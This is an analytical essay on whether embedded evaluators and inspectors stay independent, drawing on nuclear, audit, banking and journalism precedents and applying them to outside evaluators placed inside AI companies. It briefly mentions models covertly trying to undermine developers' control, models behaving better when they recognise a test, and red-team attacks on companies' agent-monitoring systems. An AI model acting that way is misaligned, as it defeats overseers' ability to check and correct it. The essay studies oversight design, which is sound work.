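*NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* (GAO, 1983) examined the five-year limit on inspectors' time at one plant. Inspectors told GAO that it took one to two years to know a plant thoroughly. Some said that after a couple of years, faults that had looked isolated began to form patterns and pointed to deeper problems. For about 20 years, Canada had stationed two inspectors at each plant without requiring them to move, and its regulator had identified no case of lost objectivity.

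GAO recommended that the NRC encourage moves without requiring them. It preferred measures such as changing an inspector's supervisor every three years and sending inspectors to another plant for about two weeks. One inspector said such visits helped because inspectors have to judge whether a plant is clean enough, which is hard to do after seeing only one.

GAO acknowledged that the NRC's tests of objectivity were limited, and the manual printed with its report shows why. It told supervisors to look for patterns, such as whether an inspector independently verified what plant staff told her, and to ignore words like "my" and "we" as trivial. The Dutch researchers later treated "we" as a sign of identification with the financial sector. The manual also counted agreeing with NRC managers about how important an event was as a sign of objectivity. If the whole agency had become too lenient, an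 inspector who still recognized a serious event would have scored worse on this measure than one who didn't.

By the 1990s the NRC's more visible problem was inexperience. Callan, who ran the agency's operations, reported in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997) that ordinary resident inspectors had been at their current plant for an average of only 1.4 years and senior ones for 2.1. Annual departures from the programme had doubled in three years, from 11% of inspectors to 22%. Many inspectors evidently left or moved on well before the five-year limit applied. Callan wrote that the limit appeared to have helped objectivity, but his paper gave no measurements of objectivity.

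A year later the NRC (1998) set the maximum at seven years, citing "the realities of the budget situation". The move to ten years came in *Staff Requirements*, a memorandum by the commission's secretary (Safford, 2025) that told staff to assess the effect on recruitment and retention. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) also gave staffing as his reason for voting in favour. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) listed inconsistent guidance on inspectors' assignments and objectivity among its investigations for that year.

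The NRC still uses short visits. Its 2026 manual for inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities requires them to spend at least one week a year at another site "to enhance objectivity", and requires a handover of about three months when a new inspector arrives. For reactors, the agency has an annual measure of objectivity through diverse experience. Aird (2026) reported in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* that this measure received the worst rating, red. Staff blamed a government shutdown and expected the rating to recover. The measure concerns inspectors' exposure to other sites, so a good rating would not show that their judgment was sound.

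After nearly fifty years of tenure limits, it is still not known whether rotating inspectors reduces their bias. Researchers could test whether inspectors let more serious faults go unreported in their last years at a plant than in their first, or count how many faults a new inspector finds in her first six months that were already there when she arrived. The change to a ten-year limit is a good opportunity to study this, because some inspectors will now stay well beyond the old limit.

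### What carries over to AI companies

When audit partners rotate, they move to another client, and nuclear inspectors move to another company's plant or back to their agency's offices, so both leave the organization they were checking. A safety researcher who moves from the biology tests to the cybersecurity tests at the same AI company is still inside the organization she checks. She keeps her shares, most of her friends and whatever she has come to believe about the company's rivals.

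Suppose a researcher spends six years at one company, and her bias grows by two points each year, whatever team she is on. In the model, her average error is 7.7 if she stays on one team. If she changes teams after three years and has to learn the new work from scratch, her average error is 9.2, because the move adds inexperience without reducing her bias. If an unbiased outsider replaces her after three years, the average error is 6.2.

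Some of her bias is probably specific to her team. She may be fond of particular developers, or reluctant to admit that she approved a weak test last year. With these invented numbers, moving her internally neither helps nor hurts overall if about half of her bias disappears when she changes teams. Internal rotation therefore looks more promising against a habit of small accommodations than against a shared belief that the company is more careful than others.

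A replacement from outside may also be biased. If a company hires people who already share its outlook, the newcomer starts with the bias that her predecessor developed on the job.

Frequent rotation is difficult because there are few experts. A team of twelve with three-year terms needs four replacements a year, and at any time a third of its members are in their first year. Compulsory moves can also drive people away. When the NRC began sending its regional inspectors to live near plants, its annual loss of reactor inspectors rose from 3.5% to 17%, according to GAO. An AI company should lose fewer people this way, because changing teams in the same building is much easier than moving a family, but a safety researcher who dislikes her new assignment can easily find work at a rival.

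The speed of AI development, however, favors shorter terms. If major releases come about every 110 days, a three-year term covers about ten of them, and much of what a checker knows about one model is soon out of date. Replacing her then loses less expertise, because she would have had to learn the next model anyway. If a newcomer needs three months to learn the job instead of a year, the best term in the fast-drift example falls from 2.8 years to about 1.6.

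That calculation assumes that all of a tester's knowledge is about the current model. An experienced tester also remembers which tests wrongly suggested that earlier models were safe, and which teams tend to describe a failure as a minor bug. She may recognise a problem only because she has seen it in three models in a row, much as the nuclear inspectors needed two years to see a pattern. A checker on a one-year term would see only about three major releases.

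A company could get some of the benefit of a successor without rotating anyone. It could announce that a colleague from another team will repeat a random share of each checker's tests within a few months, and promise that neither person will be penalized for reporting a problem early. In the simplified banking example, staying silent is no longer the better choice once the chance of exposure passes about 31%. If a repeated test catches 60% of hidden problems, the company would need to repeat slightly more than half of the tests. That is a lot of work for a small team, but the company could start with the results that mattered most to a release.

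Such a scheme would mainly catch what a checker knew and left out, as the bank's rule apparently did. It would catch sincere drift only if the colleague did not share it. A colleague who has absorbed the same assumptions at the company could repeat every test correctly and still reach the same wrong conclusion.

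## Can people lent across the boundary stay independent?

Evaluators placed inside a company can probably stay independent, depending on the length and terms of the placement, but nobody has yet observed AI evaluators for long enough to know. The question became practical in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work in their offices. If a company's staff all share a mistaken assumption, a second opinion from one of them may not catch it. An outside evaluator arrives without that assumption but may pick it up from the people she works with.

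### Which way each move pulls

Six people from METR now work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside body but have nearly as much access as the company's own staff. This is a kind of secondment, in which a person works temporarily at another organization while still employed by their own. They spend their days among Anthropic's employees, so if their beliefs drift, they will probably drift toward Anthropic's.

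Companies can also second staff to the organizations that check them. An AI company might lend an engineer to a government institute that tests models. She arrives with her employer's outlook, knows more about the systems than most of her hosts, and expects to return. The institute's staff are therefore more likely to change their minds than she is, although she could bring some of their worries back to the company.

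The British parliament's Public Accounts Committee objected to a similar practice in 2013. Large accounting firms had lent staff to the Treasury to help with new tax laws, and then advised clients on how to use those laws to pay less tax. The firms replied that their staff had given technical advice and had not decided policy. The arrangement was a problem even if nobody's beliefs changed, because the firms could profit from what their staff had learned. But a department that relies on borrowed experts may also come to see problems as the experts do.

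When a checker takes a permanent job with a company she used to check, the danger comes before the move, while she is still judging the company and hopes it will hire her. After the move, she is no longer an outside check, whatever happens to her beliefs. Such moves are common in AI safety. Two of the three people OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had come from outside checkers, according to the letter by Korbak and colleagues. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models deceive their developers. Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute between two periods at OpenAI.

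### Why auditors may not lend staff to a client

Accounting rules restrict auditors from lending staff to the companies they audit. The international ethics code, on which ICAEW bases its own, warns that a lent accountant may start to promote the client's interests, grow too familiar with its staff, or later have to check her own work. It allows only short loans and forbids the lent accountant to take on management responsibilities. Under stricter American rules, an audit firm loses its independence if one of its people acts as a client's employee, even temporarily.

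In 2014 the audit firm KPMG paid $8.2 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), some of which concerned a loan of this kind. KPMG had hired a man who had just retired from a senior post at an affiliate of an audit client, then lent him back to do his old job.

Auditors routinely work in a client's building, and these rules allow it. Their independence depends on whose work they do there. A METR researcher who reads Anthropic's monitoring records in Anthropic's office is still doing METR's work. If she redesigned the monitor and later assessed it, she would be checking her own work, with the same motive to defend it as the employee who built it.

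### What Anthropic agreed with METR

Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents embedding as a way around this, in which outsiders see the unpublished material and tell the public what they conclude.

Anthropic says the six METR employees have nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment staff. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also supplies equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the six publish. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may say publicly that it disagrees with them.

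The loss of the veto matters. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's misalignment argument under the earlier terms, the company could block the whole review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. But an evaluator who knows that the company can stop publication may soften a draft without being asked.

Redaction still leaves the company a lot of control, because even redactions with a narrow purpose, such as keeping secrets from competitors, can remove most of the evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment of automated research, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR could still give its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

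This makes belief drift harder to detect. If the six gradually became too generous to Anthropic, an outside expert would normally notice that their conclusions went further than their evidence. But readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust the judgment of the people most exposed to the company's influence.

Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access and narrower rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture, but Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

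### What OpenAI agreed with four assessors

Sam Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme covers four organizations, each with a separate task.

Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards subversion (covert attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control) and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public as essential to the deal.

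Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares its role to contract work. By the auditors' standard, Goodfire would have trouble later judging the safety of a training run it had helped to debug.

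The terms of the three clearest cases differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of the company's risk assessment staff | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
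| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Disagreement with a redaction | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and the effect of redactions |

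Apollo may publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

The rule has a sensible purpose, since one engineer's remark over lunch may be wrong. But it most restricts the information that an embedded evaluator is best placed to get. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that her team ignored a warning, and no document records it. Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and the request might reveal its source. An employee who remembers the dismissals of colleagues who had worked with outside evaluators might say nothing.

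OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends. It may screen them for legitimate reasons, such as security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But a company could use the same power to reject the strictest candidates and get a friendlier team without changing anyone's mind, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

Transluce's unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there. Public reports cannot provide this protection. The committee will hear from people outside the staff who normally prepare its evidence, though it may not act on what they say.

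Many researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed that it didn't meet Altman's pledge but was glad it existed, because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it and the partners were credible.

The advantage of a short placement is that evaluators have little time to start thinking like their hosts, but they also have little time to understand what they are looking at. Transluce will have six weeks, whereas resident nuclear inspectors said they needed one to two years to know a plant thoroughly.

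### Why outsiders need to be inside

External evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late and too narrow. Some of the worst harm could happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, and the model's answers don't reveal whether, for example, monitoring covers every internal use. And a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during development, so no test of the final model could have prevented it.

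Short placements have already produced results. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. Another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy models. According to METR's *Updates*, both exercises uncovered several new vulnerabilities. The companies' own staff had presumably been looking for them for longer.

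These exercises suited outsiders because an evaluator's opinion of the company doesn't affect whether a monitor has a flaw. Deciding whether a company has made its models safe enough is more susceptible to belief drift.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes to narrow that second kind of judgment. The developer states specific safety claims, and the evaluators try to verify or falsify each one and report publicly. Apollo borrows much of the method from auditing in other high-stakes industries. It warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

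OpenAI has adopted this format for Apollo's pilot. Two of the four claims are that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that strong tests do not elicit it. Writing the claims down at the start should slow drift, because an evaluator who has grown fond of the developers cannot replace a demanding claim with an easier one without anyone noticing. She still has to decide whether a test was "strong", and her standard for that could loosen over four months even if the wording stays the same.

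The format carries its own risk because all four claims are reassuring. An evaluator who sets out to verify them may settle for evidence that makes them believable, when the public needs someone to check whether the evidence compels belief. It would help to have part of the team look only for counterexamples, and to let the evaluators add claims that the developer would rather not make, since a company is unlikely to volunteer claims it expects to fail.

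### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named METR in September as an example of the embedded evaluators he had in mind. Gyges replied that METR could not be a meaningful check, and gave several reasons. METR's own statements confirm many of the facts Gyges cited, though not always the conclusion.

Gyges considers METR's social ties to AI companies the most serious problem. METR had itself disclosed these ties and said that it works out of Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. METR's staff were therefore meeting company staff regularly before any METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. The ties make METR look less independent, but they don't show that anyone there judges Anthropic too kindly.

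The next objection is that evaluators' organizations can receive valuable benefits other than money from the companies they assess. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Companies do give it tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models, and METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Gyges thinks the tokens would sell for many millions of dollars. Individual evaluators can't keep them, so the tokens are a weaker personal motive than shares, but METR would still lose something valuable if a company stopped providing them.

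METR's donors have ties to Anthropic too. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic, according to Gyges. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, which METR was part of until 2023. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had paid for. Gyges suspects that the money was always going to end up at METR, but admits that this is impossible to prove. Several prominent METR employees once held senior jobs at Coefficient.

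METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If the RAND money is part of that sum, it makes up about a seventh, too little to decide whether METR survives. But this doesn't show who gave the rest or what they own. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, publishes minimum conditions for independent evaluations, known as AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these conditions let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

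A donor's investments could change an evaluator's beliefs only if she knew about them and cared, or if her managers passed the pressure on. The investments could more easily affect which organizations grow. A donor who likes Anthropic may simply agree with METR's outlook and fund it, while a harsher evaluator stays small.

METR is also much smaller than the companies it examines. Gyges puts its staff at about 35, compared with thousands at Anthropic, so the six embedded people are about a sixth of METR. METR has argued in the past that outside evaluation was limited more by companies' willingness to share information than by its own capacity. That was a good argument when companies shared little, but now that one of them shares a great deal, the number of people who can read the material matters more.

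Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can withdraw the access at any time, and METR's staff know this. Bak-Coleman similarly says that AEF-1 cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, because Anthropic chose it for wider access in the autumn even though METR had said publicly in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. But METR had agreed with the rating itself. Nobody knows how either side would behave if METR concluded that a model was dangerous and Anthropic wanted to keep using it.

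METR has largely conceded the argument about its power. It has said it never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight, and it describes its purpose as informing the public. It can do that without being able to stop a release, but it cannot replace a regulator, and Gyges objects most to Amodei's suggestion that it resembles one.

None of this settles whether the beliefs of METR's staff will drift. The reviews that METR's defenders can cite came mostly from people who read documents or visited briefly. Those reviews are a useful baseline for what METR writes after its staff have spent a year inside an organization they are meant to check.

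### The record of resident bank examiners

Amodei's precedent for embedding was banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison makes the AI arrangements look better than they are in one respect, because a bank cannot send its examiners away. The precedent is also less encouraging than it sounds, because the best-known account of resident examiners describes them failing.

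After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. Beim interviewed about two dozen people at the New York Fed and reported in 2009. He described staff who were afraid to contradict their superiors, and a search for consensus that weakened findings as they moved up the hierarchy. Some interviewees thought supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and one reported seeing capture set in within three weeks.

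If that is typical, even Transluce's six weeks would be long enough. But it is one person's impression after a crisis, when everyone was looking for explanations, and three weeks seems very quick for a sincere change of belief. A newcomer who learns in three weeks which questions annoy people, and stops asking them, is censoring herself, and her beliefs may not have changed.

Beim recommended hiring people who would think for themselves and speak up. In 2011 the New York Fed recruited Carmen Segarra, an experienced lawyer, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. The Fed dismissed her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 the news organization ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on the recordings.

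In one episode, Goldman had arranged a deal that helped the Spanish bank Santander look better capitalized. Segarra's superior privately called it legal but shady. When the examiners met Goldman, they questioned it gently, and the deal stood. In another episode, Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superior pressed her to change the finding, and she refused. She believed she was fired for refusing. The New York Fed said it had dismissed her for her performance, and the courts rejected her lawsuit without deciding whether she was right about Goldman.

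The recordings are good evidence of deference but mixed evidence of drift. A supervisor who calls a deal shady has not adopted the bank's view of it, but he may have changed his mind about something else, such as how strongly an examiner should object to a legal deal. Segarra kept her judgment after months inside the bank, and her own agency removed her. Embedded evaluators could face the same problem if their managers at home value good relations with the company more than the evaluators do.

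Access also fails when a company controls what its residents see. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades in its London office. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another US bank regulator, had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted important figures on those trades from its regular reports to the examiners. Without those figures, independent examiners could have missed the danger as easily as captured ones.

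The agencies later put more distance between examiners and banks. The Federal Reserve moved important decisions about the largest banks from New York to a committee run from Washington, so that people who did not see the bankers every day would review what the resident examiners found. A panel of foreign supervisors questioned the OCC's practice of keeping large teams permanently inside banks, and the agency began rotating examiners more widely. These changes coincided with new laws and stricter capital rules, so it would be hard to tell how much they changed examiners' judgment.

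METR could copy the separation without any new law. The six people at Anthropic could gather evidence, and colleagues who never work there could write the conclusions. Some of what the six know would be lost, and Anthropic would have to let them share confidential material with more people. But if the six gradually became less critical of Anthropic, the colleagues reading their evidence would not have gone through the same change and might notice it.

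### Reporters who travelled with soldiers

A study of journalists more directly compares people who were embedded with people who were not. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US military let several hundred reporters live and travel with its units. *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (Pfau et al., 2004) compared articles by these reporters with articles by other journalists, using major American newspapers from the first days of the war.

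Embedded reporters wrote more favourably about the military in general and about individual soldiers. Their reports also focused more on particular events and less on the wider context of the war.

The reporters depended on the soldiers for food, transport and their lives, which is a much stronger bond than an evaluator is likely to form with a team of engineers. Their reports may also have been accurate, since someone who spends a week with brave and considerate people will describe them that way. Editors probably didn't assign reporters at random. The study measured published words, so it doesn't show that embedding changed what the reporters believed about the war.

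The change of subject may be the more useful warning for AI evaluators. An evaluator inside a company sees careful people trying to fix specific problems. She could describe each problem accurately and still say less and less about whether the company should be training the next model at all. A reviewer would find no errors in her report, and would notice the change only by comparing the questions she asks after six months with the ones she asked on her first day.

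Readers could also compare the reporters' accounts with those of the many others who covered the war from elsewhere. Evaluators of confidential systems have few rivals who can see the same systems. METR's parallel access at OpenAI doesn't allow such a comparison, because it covers a different company's models. Two unrelated teams inside Anthropic would allow one if they wrote separate reports before comparing notes.

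### What the hope of a job does

A placement gives an evaluator months to impress people who might hire her. In a deliberately absurd story by Bak-Coleman, a company founder leaves to start an evaluation organization and, while assessing his old company, gets an offer of four times his salary plus shares. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1's employment check would miss both the founder's recent job and the pending offer.

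Evidence from credit ratings supports the worry. Analysts at rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, and some later go to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before they moved, the analysts became more generous to their future employers but not to the other companies they rated.

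That pattern looks more like a favour than a general loss of standards, but it could be sincere. An analyst who comes to admire a company will both rate it highly and want to work there. The ratings cannot show whether the admiration came first or grew out of hope for a job, and only the latter would be motivated reasoning.

Lawyers who enforce American securities law show the opposite tendency. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal tracked 336 SEC lawyers. Those who later left for law firms that defend clients against the SEC had, on average, enforced the law more aggressively than the others. The researchers suggest that these firms want skilled litigators, and that lawyers show their skill by winning cases. But they also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

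The two results are consistent if the effect depends on what the future employer wants. The analyst's future employer benefits from a generous rating. The lawyer's future employer is usually not the defendant, and it can market the toughness she learned. An AI company has both incentives, because it would like a favorable report but also hires evaluators for their ability to find faults. Korbak and colleagues describe Balesni as one of the first people to notice that models were becoming aware of tests, which was unwelcome news for developers, and OpenAI later hired him.

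The hope of a job probably does little harm to an evaluator's search for technical flaws, and may even improve it. It is more likely to make her less willing to conclude that a company should stop using a model, since few managers hire people for reaching that conclusion. She could report ten clever vulnerabilities and still sincerely believe that none of them justifies a delay.

When a company hires from an evaluator, it also changes the balance of views among the staff who stay. Suppose five people at an evaluator put the chance of serious harm at 20% and five put it at 4%. If a company hires three of the less worried, the average estimate among those who stay rises from 12% to 15.4%. If it hires three of the more worried, the average falls to 8.6%. A company could therefore weaken its critics without meaning to, just by recruiting the people who worry most about safety.

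The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which a checker may not take certain jobs. Since 2004, US law has made senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they recently examined, and in 2016 the Federal Reserve extended its restriction to more of its examiners. If an auditor at an American firm leaves a company's audit to become the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer there, the firm cannot audit that company for a year. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments also provide for cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in an organization from that organization's evaluation.

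A cooling-off period makes a job offer less tempting but does nothing about friendships or a shared outlook. A year is also a long time in AI, and people may refuse to become evaluators if doing so would bar them from the companies where most of the jobs are. A narrower rule would require an evaluator to report any approach from the company immediately and to leave the assessment if she wants to pursue it. This would have caught the offer in Bak-Coleman's story, but not an evaluator who hopes for an offer she hasn't received.

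## Does it matter who pays, appoints and can dismiss the checkers?

Who pays and appoints checkers strongly affects what they report, but there is much less evidence that it affects what they believe. An evaluator who hopes for a job at the company is one example of a checker who depends on the party under review. That party often chooses the checker, sets the fee and can pick someone else next year. Changing those terms can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change beliefs, since a checker may see a danger clearly but lack the power or security to act on it.

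### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Plants chose and paid their own auditors. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected about half of 473 plants and worked with the regulator to change the terms for them.

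Under the old system, auditors needed a certificate from the regulator and could lose it for a false report, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

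The new terms had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat visits. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

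Under the old terms, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new terms cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

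Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part contributed, because the treated plants got them all as a package. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat visits, a plant could secretly pay an auditor to falsify the report, whatever the official fee. Without random assignment of auditors to plants, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. And an auditor whom the plant couldn't dismiss might still skip measurements if the fee didn't cover them. The accuracy bonus started a year after the rest, and the researchers have some evidence that it improved reports further, but not from a randomized comparison.

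Audit firms that worked under both sets of terms at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants with the new terms. A firm that sincerely misjudged pollution should have made the same mistake at both groups of plants, so the experiment mostly concerns false reporting and provides little evidence about belief drift. The new terms stopped plants from choosing or dropping their auditors, which made it safer for auditors to report what they found.

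The Gujarat reforms may also have affected what auditors believed, but nobody measured this. In the company-sale experiment, agents' private judgments still favored their clients when they were paid a fixed fee, but they all had a client. The Gujarat auditors effectively no longer had one, because the plant neither chose nor paid them. Telling professional auditors that they worked for an investor instead of the company changed how often they approved the company's accounts, so changing who appoints a checker might also change whose side she feels she is on.

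According to 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the study, Gujarat's regulator responded by starting to change its rules to make audits independent.

AI companies could pay into a similar pool and let an outside body assign evaluators at random. But because there are so few qualified evaluators, random assignment would achieve less than it did in Gujarat. If there were five and a company considered two of them friendly, it would still get a friendly one 40% of the time, though that is much better than letting it choose a friendly one every time.

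Repeat visits would be harder to copy, because only some of an evaluator's conclusions can be rechecked. A second team can test whether the same filter blocks the same dangerous answers, just as a second laboratory can measure the same chimney, but no test can measure whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A bonus for accuracy would therefore reward evaluators for care on the questions that can be rechecked, which are the ones where drift does the least damage.

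### Two supervisors for one bank

State-chartered American banks have two supervisors, one state and one federal. Since the 1990s the two have mostly taken turns examining each bank, on a fixed cycle of 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that each gave to the same banks. The working paper covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. Because the schedule determined which supervisor came, federal examiners were no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank was in worse shape.

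Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors raised ratings more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades. The difference was largest in the rating for management quality, where examiners probably have the most discretion.

States whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones had higher rates of bank failure. A bank that got especially lenient ratings from its state was also more likely to end up in severe trouble. Although the state supervisors knew the local banks better, their leniency probably delayed action that the banks needed.

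Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment explained more of state supervisors' leniency than anything else they tested. Shortages of money and skilled staff also played a part, but they found no support for the idea that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. A state official answers to people who suffer when a local bank stops lending. She may sincerely believe that a struggling bank deserves more time, or her superiors may want her to allow it. The ratings can't show which of these is true, and nothing in them suggests that state supervisors started out strict and became lenient. The study is still good evidence that the choice of agency affects the result of a check.

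Two evaluators with different funders could take turns reviewing an AI company's risk reports in the same way, and a persistent difference between their assessments would be a warning sign. The banking study gives a reason to use both at once instead. Before the law made state and federal supervisors alternate, both examined each bank in every period, and supervision became more lenient after the change. The researchers also found signs that banks tidied their books as a federal examination approached.

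### Shares or cash for safety staff

A safety researcher's employer usually pays her partly in shares, so she has the most money at stake in the most important decisions. Suppose her salary is $300,000 and she holds shares worth $2 million. If delaying a model would lower the share price by 3%, a successful objection would cost her $60,000, or about ten weeks' salary. If she persuaded the company to stop building frontier models and its value fell by 80%, she would lose $1.6 million, more than five years' salary.

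Her expected loss is smaller if her opinion seldom decides whether the model is released. If it changes the outcome one time in ten, objecting costs her $6,000 on average. But employees usually earn their shares over several years and lose any they haven't yet earned if they leave, so a researcher who fears dismissal has more at stake than the share price. Shares can give her a reason to keep quiet as well as a reason to believe the model is safe.

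The most commonly proposed remedy is to pay safety staff in cash rather than shares. Commenters debated it at length in late 2025 under Joe Carlsmith's post about leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. One, who had asked why Carlsmith would take shares, argued that evidence about AI risk is so ambiguous that even honourable people will rationalize. He thought this was why society generally prefers powerful people not to have extreme conflicts of interest.

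An Anthropic employee who held shares disagreed, saying they had never noticed the shares affecting them when they argued for something that would cost the company money. Another participant replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, which research on motivated reasoning supports. The employee conceded that outsiders had good reason to doubt the claim about the shares.

The employee's better argument was that colleagues and surroundings distort judgment far more than shares do. They guessed that a decision such as living in Berkeley or San Francisco affects how a person sees these questions at least ten times as much as owning shares does, though nobody has measured this. Someone else in the discussion accepted that this might be true but concluded that safety staff should still refuse shares, and should also have a plan for resisting the views of the people around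 them.

Giving the money away is a possible compromise. The employee had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of their shares, and said that Anthropic matches some donations, at three to one for relatively early staff. Such a pledge weakens the selfish motive but can strengthen the altruistic one. If the researcher with $2 million in shares pledges half, and the company matches this three to one in shares, her charities can expect $4 million. A 3% fall in the share price then costs her $30,000 and the charities $120,000. A person who took the job to do good might mind the second loss more. The employee made a similar point about colleagues, who planned to give much larger sums to the same kinds of causes, so turning down one's own shares would hardly change one's interest in the company's success.

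Owning shares could even make a researcher's warning more persuasive inside the company. One participant imagined a researcher telling colleagues that stopping would cost her as much as it cost them. The same participant thought outsiders would trust her more if she had no shares, because they can't easily tell what is in a company's interest.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He added that it could do more than bias judgment, since someone might see clearly what was best for the world and still prefer what was best for their shares. He thought refusing the shares would remove much of the problem, though a salary creates some of the same pressure. He weighed this against the good that donations could do and personal reasons such as security, family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He decided to accept the shares for the time being and keep the question open.

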